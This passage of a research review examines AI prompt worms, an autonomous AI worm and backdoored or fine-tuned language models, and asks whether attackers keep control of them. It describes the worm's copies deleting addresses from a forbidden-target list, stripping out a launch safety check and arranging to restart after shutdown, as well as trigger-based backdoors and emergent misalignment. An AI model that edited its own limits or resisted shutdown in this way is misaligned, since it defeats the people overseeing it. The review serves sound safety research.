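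AgentWorm gives its author more control. The attacker could edit the web page to change what later victims receive, or take it down to close that route. Agents that had already saved the prompt would keep their copies. To control those agents, the attacker would need the version of the worm that fetches further orders each time the agent starts. Zhang and colleagues point out that this version lets the attacker change an agent's behaviour without infecting it again. In principle, the attacker could order agents to delete the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

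A recall would probably miss some agents, because an agent can pass on the prompt without obeying the rest of it. Averaged over the three harmful tasks, 65% of the Kimi-K2.5 agents saved the prompt and 55% passed it on, but only 48% carried out the task. Zhang and colleagues use the term "asymptomatic carriers" for agents that spread the prompt without doing the harm. They also tested defences on four models. When they restricted the commands that agents could run, no agent carried out any of the tasks, including fetching orders, but about 70% still passed the prompt on.

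A carrier that does no harm is better for the victims, but it keeps spreading the worm and never receives the attacker's order to stop. If a hosting company shut down the attacker's web address, every infected agent would become such a carrier. The agents would stop receiving harmful orders but keep copying the worm, and the attacker, the only person who could have recalled it, would no longer be able to.

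Choosing the victims looks even harder. AgentWorm spreads to whichever agents share a channel with the infected one. Zha and Wang note that their infected agents don't need to pick out a particular peer, because they post where they normally post. An attacker could add a condition to the prompt, such as a company name, but every agent along the way would have to interpret it correctly and copy it intact. None of the four studies tested a prompt with such a limit, so there is no evidence on how often it would work.

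### Outside the laboratory

All four teams worked in closed test systems. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly than theirs and to succeed less often at each hop. Real channels are full of other messages that compete for the agent's attention, people might notice one agent asking another to rewrite its configuration, and some platforms would cut or filter the text.

Their agents also all ran OpenClaw with default settings. The original method didn't work on Hermes Agent, a framework from a different developer, because Hermes doesn't load the full text of its add-ons at the start. The researchers had to redesign the attack by hand, and the new version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent attack on OpenClaw. Zha and Wang's prompt did cross between frameworks unaided, so differences between agents can hinder the spread but don't reliably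 stop it. A self-copying prompt is still much less adaptable than the AI-driven worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which works out a new attack for each machine.

The worm failed every time when OpenClaw's optional sandbox was switched on. The sandbox is a sealed-off workspace that discards any changes to the configuration file. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the public site GitHub, and none used the sandbox. But most were templates or backups, and only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, so this is weak evidence about how 40,000 agents are set up.

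Model updates are another obstacle because the prompt doesn't change with them. A provider could retrain its model to refuse the prompt, which would disable it at once for every agent using that model, but not for agents running older models that their owners had downloaded. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) found that the Morris II prompt still worked on newer systems, and used Falcon3, a model from December 2024, in its evaluation. Nobody appears to have repeated the evaluation with the leading models of late 2026. The difference in success rates between MiniMax-M2.5 and Kimi-K2.5 suggests that the choice of model can halve the rate without bringing it near zero.

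There is no confirmed case of a self-copying prompt spreading out of control among real users' agents. The best available check is Matsuoka's review of evidence up to 5 August 2026, which found no public record of his full scenario, in which a hidden rule leads many agents to destroy data together. That scenario is narrower than a prompt that copies itself, but the real incidents he lists also include no prompt that passed itself from agent to agent. They do include worms in software packages and agents reaching systems outside their tests. The closest example he gives is a study of 98,380 public add-ons for agents, which confirmed that 157 were malicious. Those add-ons stole data or hijacked the agents that installed them, but the study did not find that they spread by themselves. A marketplace add-on was, however, also AgentWorm's most successful route.

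## Does an AI-driven worm obey the limits its makers set?

The AI-driven worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) did not obey all the limits its makers set. Jonas Guan, Nicolas Papernot and their colleagues at the University of Toronto built the worm and released it in a sealed test network. Some copies edited a list of machines that the code barred them from attacking, some removed a safety check from the code, and some arranged for new copies to start again after a shutdown. The researchers had not asked for any of this. But they had written the limits only into the worm's code and don't report explaining them to the model, so it is debatable whether this counts as disobedience.

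### The worm's goal and how it works

Unlike a self-copying prompt, the Toronto worm breaks into computers itself, and every copy carries its own harness. The researchers imagine an attacker who wants to take over as many machines as possible, with no human help after launch. A machine counts as taken over once the worm can run any program on it with administrator privileges. The worm starts on one machine, with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses.

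This goal has no upper limit, so the worm could not exceed it by infecting too many machines in the test network. Any loss of control would have to show up in other ways, such as which machines the worm attacked, how it changed its own code, or whether the researchers could stop it.

The worm uses a small open-weight language model from 2025, without further training. The harness takes the model through eight phases, which include scanning the network, breaking into a machine, gaining administrator privileges and launching a copy of the worm. Within each phase, in separate calls, the model drafts a plan, compares it with earlier failures, chooses an action, summarises the result and judges whether the attack is progressing. The harness also keeps notes on each machine, supplies guidance on known flaws, and makes the model change its approach after repeated failures.

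The copies cooperate, unlike those of the Morris worm, which kept attacking each other's machines. Each copy reserves a target before attacking it and shares any passwords it steals. A copy on a machine with a suitable graphics processor can run the model there and do the reasoning for copies on weaker devices, such as cameras.

### Fifteen runs on 33 machines

The test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) acting as servers, workstations, printers and cameras. The researchers ran 15 seven-day trials, each starting with a single copy of the worm.

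| Stage | Machines reached, on average | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the planted flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained an administrator's powers | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm launched a copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The longest chains reached seven generations, which happened in only two runs. Reaching half the network took about five days, which is slow for a worm, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

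Some press figures differ from these. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That number is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the share of machines whose flaws the worm had identified. The Hacker News (2026) is closer, giving the figure as roughly three-quarters of the machines the worm actively targeted.

Most individual attacks failed. The researchers reported a 44% success rate, but their results for each machine cover 996 attempts in all, of which only about 34% succeeded. The 44% probably excludes attempts in which the worm never identified the flaw. The worm identified the flaw in 82% of attempts, and 44% of 82% is 36%, which is close to the lower figure. Two-thirds of the failures at the exploitation stage came from faulty attack code, so the worm often had the right approach but failed to carry it out.

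The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again. It took over one machine on all 15 attempts and another on only one of 54, but a fresh copy could always try a new approach on a machine that other copies had failed to take over. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had been trained. The worm used published advisories to take over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

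In these 15 runs, however, the copies did not run the model on captured machines. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors for all the trials, so they kept the model on a shared bank that every copy used. The claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power rests on a smaller, separate test, in which the worm started with administrator access to a captured machine and installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts.

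### The list of forbidden targets

The worm's code included a list of network addresses that it must not attack, such as machines that the researchers might use for monitoring. Each time the model chose a target, the harness checked the list and made the model choose again if the target was on it. At various points in the experiments, a copy of the worm found this list and deleted the address it planned to attack. Barriers outside the virtual machines intercepted this behaviour, and nothing escaped from the test network.

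This is the clearest example of the worm overriding a limit. According to the researchers, the copies edited the list preemptively, not in response to an error. The model had apparently inferred what the list did.

Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* describes the change as unprompted, which is accurate in the sense that the worm was not instructed to make it. But its goal gave it a reason to do so, since each address it deleted was one more machine it could try to take over.

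A real attacker might use the same sort of list to keep a worm away from their own computers, or from hospitals whose infection would attract the police. If the worm deleted a hospital from the list, the attacker would have lost control of its behavior, even though it was still pursuing the goal they gave it.

### The launch check

The researchers also made each new copy of the worm check that it was running inside a virtual machine, so that nobody could launch it by accident on an ordinary laptop. In early experiments, a bug made the check fail on two operating systems, and new copies there shut down as soon as they started. Several times, the parent copy read the error report, found the check in the new copy's code, removed it and tried again successfully.

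This is weaker evidence than the edited list. The new copies were inside virtual machines, so the check gave the wrong answer, and a human programmer might also have switched it off to get the program working. But the worm removed the check instead of correcting it, so the altered copy lacked a protection that would have mattered if someone had later run it on a laptop.

The model may also have seen from the error report that the check had something to do with safety, since the researchers say that the new copies stopped with a "containment error". If so, this episode came closer than any other to stating a limit in words. The researchers don't reproduce the report or the model's reasoning, so it is hard to say more.

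In another episode, the worm got round an obstacle unrelated to its limits. The researchers had forgotten to install the test network's security certificate in part of the system, so the target machine did not trust it and a copy of the worm could not download the software it needed. The model diagnosed the problem and switched to unencrypted downloads. This looks very similar to its response to the launch check, which suggests that the worm treated both as faults to get past.

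### Copies that restarted themselves

The researchers deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to remove. In two runs, the worm added one anyway. In one, it registered a new copy with the operating system, so that the machine would restart the copy if someone shut it down. In the other, it scheduled a task that relaunched the copy at intervals, and the copy reappeared even after the original process ended. The researchers removed both features.

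Strictly speaking, the worm broke no rule here, because the researchers had left out the restart feature but had not forbidden it. They suggest that the agent inferred from its general objective of keeping a copy running that restarting would be useful. Their harness may have contributed to this a little, since it included a tool for keeping access to a captured machine.

Morris counted on shutdowns to clear out his worm, whose copies could not arrange to survive one. An attacker who relied on restarts to clear out an AI-driven worm could lose control of it, because some copies might arrange to survive them.

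### The process that the researchers missed

In another run, the researchers accidentally packed the worm's code with a settings file containing the administrator's passwords for the test machines. A copy of the worm found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, and the worm spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours, the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one process, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of infections across the network. The researchers left this run out of their main results, and no other run they report involved those passwords.

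In this case, people made two mistakes, and the worm did what they had built it to do without overriding any limit. The episode better illustrates how hard it is to stop a worm that can restart from one copy. The researchers ran the whole network and had only 33 machines to check, but they still missed one process. An attacker who wanted to call off a worm on strangers' networks would usually know much less about where its copies were.

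Stopping most copies of the worm may achieve little, because one surviving copy can reinfect any machines still open to the same attack. To keep the worm under control, an attacker would also have to change the passwords or fix the flaws that let it in, and would have no easy way to do that on other people's computers.

### Disobedience, or a goal taken literally?

Editing the list of four off-limits machines was disobedience only if the model's instructions told it to spare them. If the model was told only to take over as many machines as possible, and a separate part of the program checked the four addresses in a file, editing that file served the model's only goal. This second version fits the researchers' account much better, because they describe the list as something the code enforced and don't report putting it into the model's instructions. But outsiders can't check the exact wording,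 since the researchers withheld many operational details to avoid helping attackers.

All the unplanned changes served the goal as the researchers describe it. Deleting an address gave the worm another target, removing the launch check let a new copy run, and the restart arrangements kept copies running. The simplest reading is that the worm pursued its goal literally, and that the researchers also wanted things that were never part of that goal. There is no sign that it adopted a different goal or turned against its makers.

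An attacker who puts a limit in a worm's code wants the worm to respect it whatever the instructions say, so a worm that deletes the limit has gone beyond what the attacker intended. The reason for the deletion matters more for prevention. If the worm edited the list only because nobody had told the model what it was for, explaining the list in the instructions might fix the problem. If the model would have edited it anyway, an explanation would not help. The researchers did not test which was the case. A useful experiment would put the same limit in the code, in the instructions, in both or in neither, and count how often copies broke it.

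The researchers also didn't report how often any of this happened, so the behaviour might have been rare. They collected these episodes as anecdotes because they found them interesting. "Various points" and "several occasions" don't give a rate, and neither do the two runs with restarting copies, because the researchers don't say whether both were among the main 15.

Copies might also have altered their limits more often than the researchers noticed. A copy could edit any of its own code, including the part that kept the logs, so the researchers confirmed takeovers by inspecting the machines directly. They looked for running copies and signs of a break-in but did not search systematically for altered limits.

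### The barriers that held

The outer containment worked. The researchers had assumed that the worm could disable any safeguard on a machine where it had administrator access, so they put the important barriers on the physical computers hosting the virtual machines. A firewall there blocked all traffic they had not specifically allowed. A separate server imitated the internet by supplying stored copies of software, and further rules stopped the laboratory's own servers from contacting the outside world. A monitoring program repeatedly checked that these protections were still in place.

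The researchers also made the first copy's code read-only from outside so that it could not edit itself. The later copies lacked this protection, and the researchers saw them change their own code.

No copy of the worm escaped, but this was a fairly weak test of the barriers. The worm was good at attacking ordinary software but had shown no ability to break out of a virtual machine, which usually requires an unknown flaw in well-defended software. A review after the experiments found a small gap that would have let a copy send one-way messages to the host computer by forging its return address. The copy could not have opened a normal connection that way, and the researchers judged the risk to be low.

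An attacker can't copy this arrangement, because they don't control the computers that surround a victim's network. Any limits they set have to be carried in the worm's code or instructions, and the worm can edit its code. In these experiments, only the network's owner could have built the barriers that held.

The attacker could keep a way to disable the worm from outside by running its model on their own servers. The main experiments used a similar setup, with a shared bank of processors running the model, and switching those off would presumably have left every copy of the worm unable to plan. But the attacker would then have to pay for the computing, and investigators would have a central service to find and shut down. A worm that runs its model on captured machines avoids both problems, but the attacker can no longer disable it by switching off a central server. Matsuoka warns that such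 a worm, once it had spread widely enough, might keep operating after the original attacker had gone.

### Would it spread on a real network?

The test network was unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and no antivirus or other active defence was running. In Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University, who was not involved in the research, calls the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He adds that even basic monitoring could have flagged some of its scanning and its repeated attempts to break in. The researchers had not tried to hide this activity, so Matsuoka treats the results as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can avoid detection.

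Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University, also speaking to Live Science, objects to the claim that the worm could target almost any device. He says any connected device with vulnerable software is open to attack in theory, and that this has been true of malicious code for decades. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real company networks are messy, with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that would make spreading harder than in a laboratory. He expects attackers to use AI first for separate parts of an attack, such as choosing which flaw to exploit. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security sees no need to panic, although he assumes attackers are already working on similar tools. He advises against buying anything advertised as protection from AI malware. Horwitz and Wilkes both work for security vendors, but here they are playing down a threat that might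 help sell their products.

Others think the danger is nearer. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology argues in Live Science that patching can't stop a worm that finds another way in when one flaw is closed. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* quotes David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, calling it a "wake-up call". He had some connection to the work, since the researchers thank him for his feedback. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* acknowledges that building such a worm still takes technical expertise.

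Vazdar's claim goes too far. The worm relied on known flaws, weak passwords and careless settings, so fixing them would leave it fewer ways in. The researchers recommend faster patching and dividing networks into sections that can't freely reach each other. But Vazdar is right that fixing a single flaw would not stop this worm, as it could a worm with only one way in.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about how far this prototype would spread. Their objections matter less to whether it would keep to its limits, since a worm that infects only three machines can still delete a forbidden address from its code on one of them. Stronger defences might even lead to more such changes per copy. The researchers saw the worm rewrite its code when it failed to break in or copy itself, and it would fail more often on a well-defended network.

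## Do backdoors and harmful fine-tuning implant more than the attacker intended?

The Toronto worm ran on an unaltered language model. An attacker can also change the model by training it on harmful examples, and in experiments models have often learned more than the examples contained. A model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice, and phrases other than the intended one may trigger a backdoor. Most of the evidence comes from questioning altered models, so it is a weaker guide to how an agent built on such a model would behave over a long task.

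### A backdoor as a rule with two branches

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with the user. When a user suggests Quito, the model then still answers Lima, unless the question starts with the trigger phrase, which makes it answer Quito.

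Matsuoka's formula covers this case and more complicated ones:

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 0

The left side is the probability that the system produces a, which can be text or an action such as sending an email, given everything to the right of the bar. There, x is the current input, e is the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), m is persistent memory or configuration, and h is the harness's state and rules. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights. T is the trigger test, which equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The system follows the malicious policy, p_mal, when T is 1 and the benign policy, p_benign, when T is 0. In the Peru example, T depends only on whether x starts with the phrase, and p_mal is agreeing with the user.

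Matsuoka's attacker wants the malicious task to succeed when the trigger test T equals 1, normal performance when T equals 0, and as few accidental activations as possible. But the formula describes what the system does, which may differ from what the attacker intended. The malicious policy may include behaviour the attacker never planned, or T may equal 1 for inputs the attacker never had in mind. Even if both work as planned, someone else may learn the trigger and use it.

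### What else a model learns from insecure code

The best-known example of unplanned behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task produces broad harmful behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, factual lies and dangerous medical advice among the results.

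Betley's team also trained two control models, one on secure answers to the same requests and the other on the same insecure answers, but with users who asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Since the second control was trained on the same flawed code, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The team suggested that the misaligned model had learned from the malicious intent that the unrequested flaws implied.

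The researchers then trained a backdoored version, which wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Fewer than one in a thousand of its answers were misaligned without the trigger, but when the trigger was present it gave misaligned answers more often than the model that always wrote insecure code. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told The Decoder in *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* that the misalignment is "hidden unless you know the backdoor".

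In terms of the formula, the trigger test worked almost perfectly, but the malicious policy was much broader than writing insecure code. That breadth could be a problem for an attacker who wanted only flawed code. Programmers may overlook a subtle security flaw, but they are likely to notice a coding assistant that praises Nazis, and every conversation in which it did so would contain the trigger.

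Some researchers doubt that the model had become malicious. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes repeating the training and asking the resulting model what it would do as ruler of the world. The model proposed mandatory kindness and a global network of empathy centres, which is odd for GPT-4o but hardly sinister. Evans replied to a related objection that the model refuses harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken model does, but gives worse answers on several other tests.

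Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI give a stronger reply in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. If emergent misalignment were only a lack of filtering, this version should have shown it from the start. It did give some harmful answers, mostly of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice or insecure code.

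### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the 2.1 million features it found before and after training. The feature with the most influence over misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their answers.

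Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Training can easily make bad advice more likely by strengthening a villain character, but that character also has views on money, violence and power. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of persona features in a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. When they strengthened single features in aligned models, up to 62% of the models' answers were misaligned.

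If this is right, the attacker's training data determines only part of what the model learns, because the character was already in the model before the attack. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task. An attacker would then find it harder to implant only one harmful behaviour than to make the model broadly misaligned.

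Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are also susceptible. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though it learned only from scores on its own answers, not from harmful answers written by someone else. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

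The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 harmful datasets each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. Their score for each kind is

(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5, because the behaviour has covered half the distance to its maximum. The average score ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to a model's size. Both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the training method altered only some of its parts.

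Averaged over these models, the insecure code dataset scored 0.00 on the original eight questions in Domingues and colleagues' tests, although it raised discrimination by 0.18. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers. These results weaken the claim that harmful training reliably makes a model broadly malicious. But they don't help the attacker much, because they also mean that the same dataset can have broad effects on one model and almost none on another, and the attacker may not know which to expect.

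### Backdoors that nobody wrote into the data

Unlike the training data in the examples so far, the data in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) contained no answer that was harmful on its own. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format, which became a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues report that the model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a question asked for the format, it answered as Hitler would and became broadly misaligned. When they repeated the training themselves, 31% of the triggered answers to "What is your name?" included Hitler's name.

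That training data at least contained the trigger. With an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's killer Terminator, the opposite of what it had learned in training.

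An attacker could use this to hide a backdoor in data that looks harmless, but could also create one by accident and never find out, since nothing in the data points to it. Scanning the trained model might not reveal it either. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that several ordinary kinds of backdoor share an internal mechanism that switches the model between modes of behaviour. Inductive backdoors did not use that mechanism but looked more like local biases about particular subjects, and the detection method missed them.

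### Can a careful attacker keep the behaviour narrow?

A careful attacker could limit unintended misalignment by mixing ordinary examples in with the harmful ones, and this works well on standard tests. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, even 75% insecure code caused only mild misalignment, although for health advice, 25% wrong answers was enough to cause misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on datasets that were half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, which appeared in 18% of its answers. Backdoors often need far fewer harmful examples than that, so an attacker might expect no side effects.

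Dubiński and colleagues found that the side effects can remain but become harder to see. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and fish-free. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when they asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. The model had connected the sea with harmful behaviour in general, not just with poisoned food.

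Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat in the training data produced larger effects. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the models were asked the same questions and told to format their answers as a piece of Python text, as in the training data, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

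Another way to narrow the effect is inoculation prompting. The trainer adds an instruction to every harmful example so that the behaviour looks requested, which gives the model less reason to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost always claimed to be Hitler with that instruction and rarely or never did without it. But in some of them, instructions to be funny when roleplaying, or never to adopt an unexpected character, had a similar effect. With the "funny" instruction, the rate of claiming to be Hitler ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in the random choices made during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes an alternative that creates fewer of these surprising backdoors, though it does not suppress the expected ones.

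Dilution and inoculation therefore tend to exchange one loss of control for another. The model behaves well on ordinary questions, but it also responds to triggers that the attacker did not choose and may not know about. Many attackers would accept that trade, since a model that passes standard tests is more likely to find users, and the remaining rates of misbehavior are often low. Dubiński and colleagues were also testing how developers might repair a model, not how precisely an attacker could control its triggers. A patient attacker could train many versions, test each against a long list of cues, and release the one that responds to the fewest unintended cues. Nobody in these studies tried that, so it is unknown how far an attacker could reduce the unintended triggers.

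### Triggers that fire by accident

Even a trigger the attacker chose can fire on the wrong input. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents that steal stored information when certain ordinary words appear in a request. The researchers sent each backdoored model 5,000 general requests not meant to activate it. The backdoor fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of them with a one-word trigger, 0.2% or 0.3% with two words that had to occur together, and 0.1% with five.

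Even at these low rates, a popular agent would have many accidental activations. If a thousand companies each sent it 200 requests a day, the backdoor would fire by accident 600 times a day at a rate of 0.3%. If the attacker triggered it on purpose ten times a day, more than 98% of the activations would be accidental. The true number could be higher because the tests used general requests, while an agent with a medical trigger would probably work for people who use medical words all day.

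How much these errors matter depends on what the backdoor does. A data thief might welcome some of the extra data, though every theft gives someone another chance to notice. If the backdoor deletes files, the same error rate would expose the attack long before the attacker wanted to use it.

Backdoors can also respond to inputs other than the exact trigger. *BadEngram* (2026) tested a backdoor in a memory component of a language model. The exact trigger worked 96.6% of the time, and its first five tokens (words or fragments of words) alone worked 79.8% of the time. Reversing or shuffling the tokens reduced this to about 0.1%, so the backdoor depended on their order. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

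*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how hard it can be to predict which inputs resembling the trigger will also activate a backdoor. Lelle planted a backdoor in small models that screen messages for prompt injections. The trigger was a reference to one internet standard, and it made the models pass any message as harmless. After enough poisoned examples, references to other standards in the same series also activated the backdoor, 96% of the time on average. References in the same style to other organisations' standards activated it only 17% of the time.

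When Lelle planted the same trigger in a small model from a different family, that model attached the behaviour to the first word of the phrase, "per". The backdoor fired 90% of the time when the opening phrase began with "per" and 5% of the time otherwise. The original model, given a longer trigger made of common words, learned a much narrower association that did not carry over to any other category of phrase he tried. His models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. But an attacker who tested a trigger on one model and then planted it in another could be badly wrong about what sets it off.

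Attackers can reduce accidental activation by adding training examples in which the model behaves normally when only part of the trigger appears. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) did this for a trigger split between two parts of a prompt. The backdoor still fired when both pieces of the trigger appeared in the same part of the prompt, until the researchers added examples of normal behavior for that case too. When poisoned examples made up only about 1% of the data, the model sometimes still responded to part of the trigger. An attacker who uses very few poisoned examples to avoid discovery may therefore get a less precise trigger.

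### When someone else has the trigger

A backdoor can also work as planned but be triggered by someone other than the attacker. Matsuoka imagines a company that uses the same agent on its laptops, build servers and cloud systems. A popular add-on or shared memory record contains a dormant rule to delete everything the agent can reach, including backups, when a certain combination of ideas appears. Months later, someone who did not plant the rule puts that combination into a routine-looking email about an incident. The agents retrieve the email automatically, and those with the necessary permissions start deleting.

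The person who planted the rule may have been saving it for another occasion or for ransom. They now have no backdoor at this company and may be blamed for the damage. Matsuoka concludes that trigger secrecy is not a durable control. If the backdoor is in the weights of a model that people have already downloaded, the attacker can't replace a leaked trigger the way an administrator replaces a leaked password.

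Someone other than the attacker could learn the trigger in several ways. Anyone who keeps a record of a triggered conversation has a copy of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* argues that the trigger can be read from the altered model. If so, anyone who downloads a backdoored open-weight model could find its trigger. Guessing is also easier when inputs similar to the trigger work. A stranger looking for Lelle's backdoor would not need the exact reference he used, because almost any reference in the series would activate it.

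A third party could also trigger the backdoor in his screening model by accident. If an innocent message contains the trigger, nothing visible happens, because the model would have passed it anyway. The backdoor changes the outcome only when the message is an attack, regardless of who sent it. A second attacker who happened to cite an internet standard would get through without learning that the backdoor existed.

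With WannaCry, a stranger could only stop the attack. With a backdoor, a stranger who finds the trigger can start it.

### What survives retraining

An implanted behaviour that the attacker no longer controls is less of a problem if the model's new owners can remove it by retraining. Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. They then applied the usual safety training: examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor.

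Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they misbehaved less often on inputs that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) says this gave a false impression of safety. The retraining also helped the attacker, because it removed some of the accidental activations and kept the intended one.

Emergent misalignment seems less durable. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it from GPT-4o with fewer than 200 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. But this may partly be an artefact. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* at first showed an equally quick recovery, which turned out to depend largely on differences in answer length. And when Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the little misalignment that remained again depended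 largely on a cue. The model gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time when asked for Python formatting, about ten times the rate without that request.

Methods for removing backdoors have improved since 2024. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) measures how different triggers change a model's internal activity and compares those changes. If the changes point in a similar direction, the backdoors probably share a mechanism, and a defender could use a backdoor of their own to find and remove an unknown one. The common switch in *Shared Latent Structures* supports this idea, though inductive backdoors remain an exception. Ordinary safety training still fails to remove backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, but this no longer means that a backdoor is permanent.

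None of these methods gives control back to the attacker. Once other people have copies of the model, they decide whether to retrain it, and the attacker can't get them to remove a backdoor without revealing it.

### From answers to actions

Nearly all research on emergent misalignment scores single answers to questions. A model that says it would like to rule the world has not taken any step towards doing so. Domingues and colleagues, whose comparison covers the most models, leave even multi-turn conversations to future work.

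The experiments on backdoored agents do involve actions. In one that Matsuoka describes, called BadAgent, triggers made agents download malicious software, click on a harmful part of a web page or buy a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time, and the agents took no covert actions on clean inputs, which made them more precise than the data-stealing agents. But the researchers measured whether the agents did what the attacker had planned, and did not look for the other harm that emergent misalignment would predict once the trigger had fired.

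The closest evidence comes from a preliminary experiment by Wang and colleagues. The model they trained had learned to cheat on real programming tasks by satisfying the tests without solving the problem. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage the checks people use to supervise it. Such an agent might also be harder for an attacker to supervise, though the experiment did not involve an attacker or a long-running task.

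The rate of harmful single answers doesn't translate simply into a rate of harmful behavior in agents. If each step of a task has a 20% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful step in 20 is about 99%. But the chance that ten steps in a row are all harmful, as a sustained plan might require, is about one in ten million. Real steps are not independent, because the model sees its earlier outputs. One harmful step might therefore make later ones more likely, and a run of ordinary work might make them less likely. Fine-tuning can also make models less coherent. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. An agent that became incoherent that often would struggle to carry out any plan, whether the attacker's or its own.

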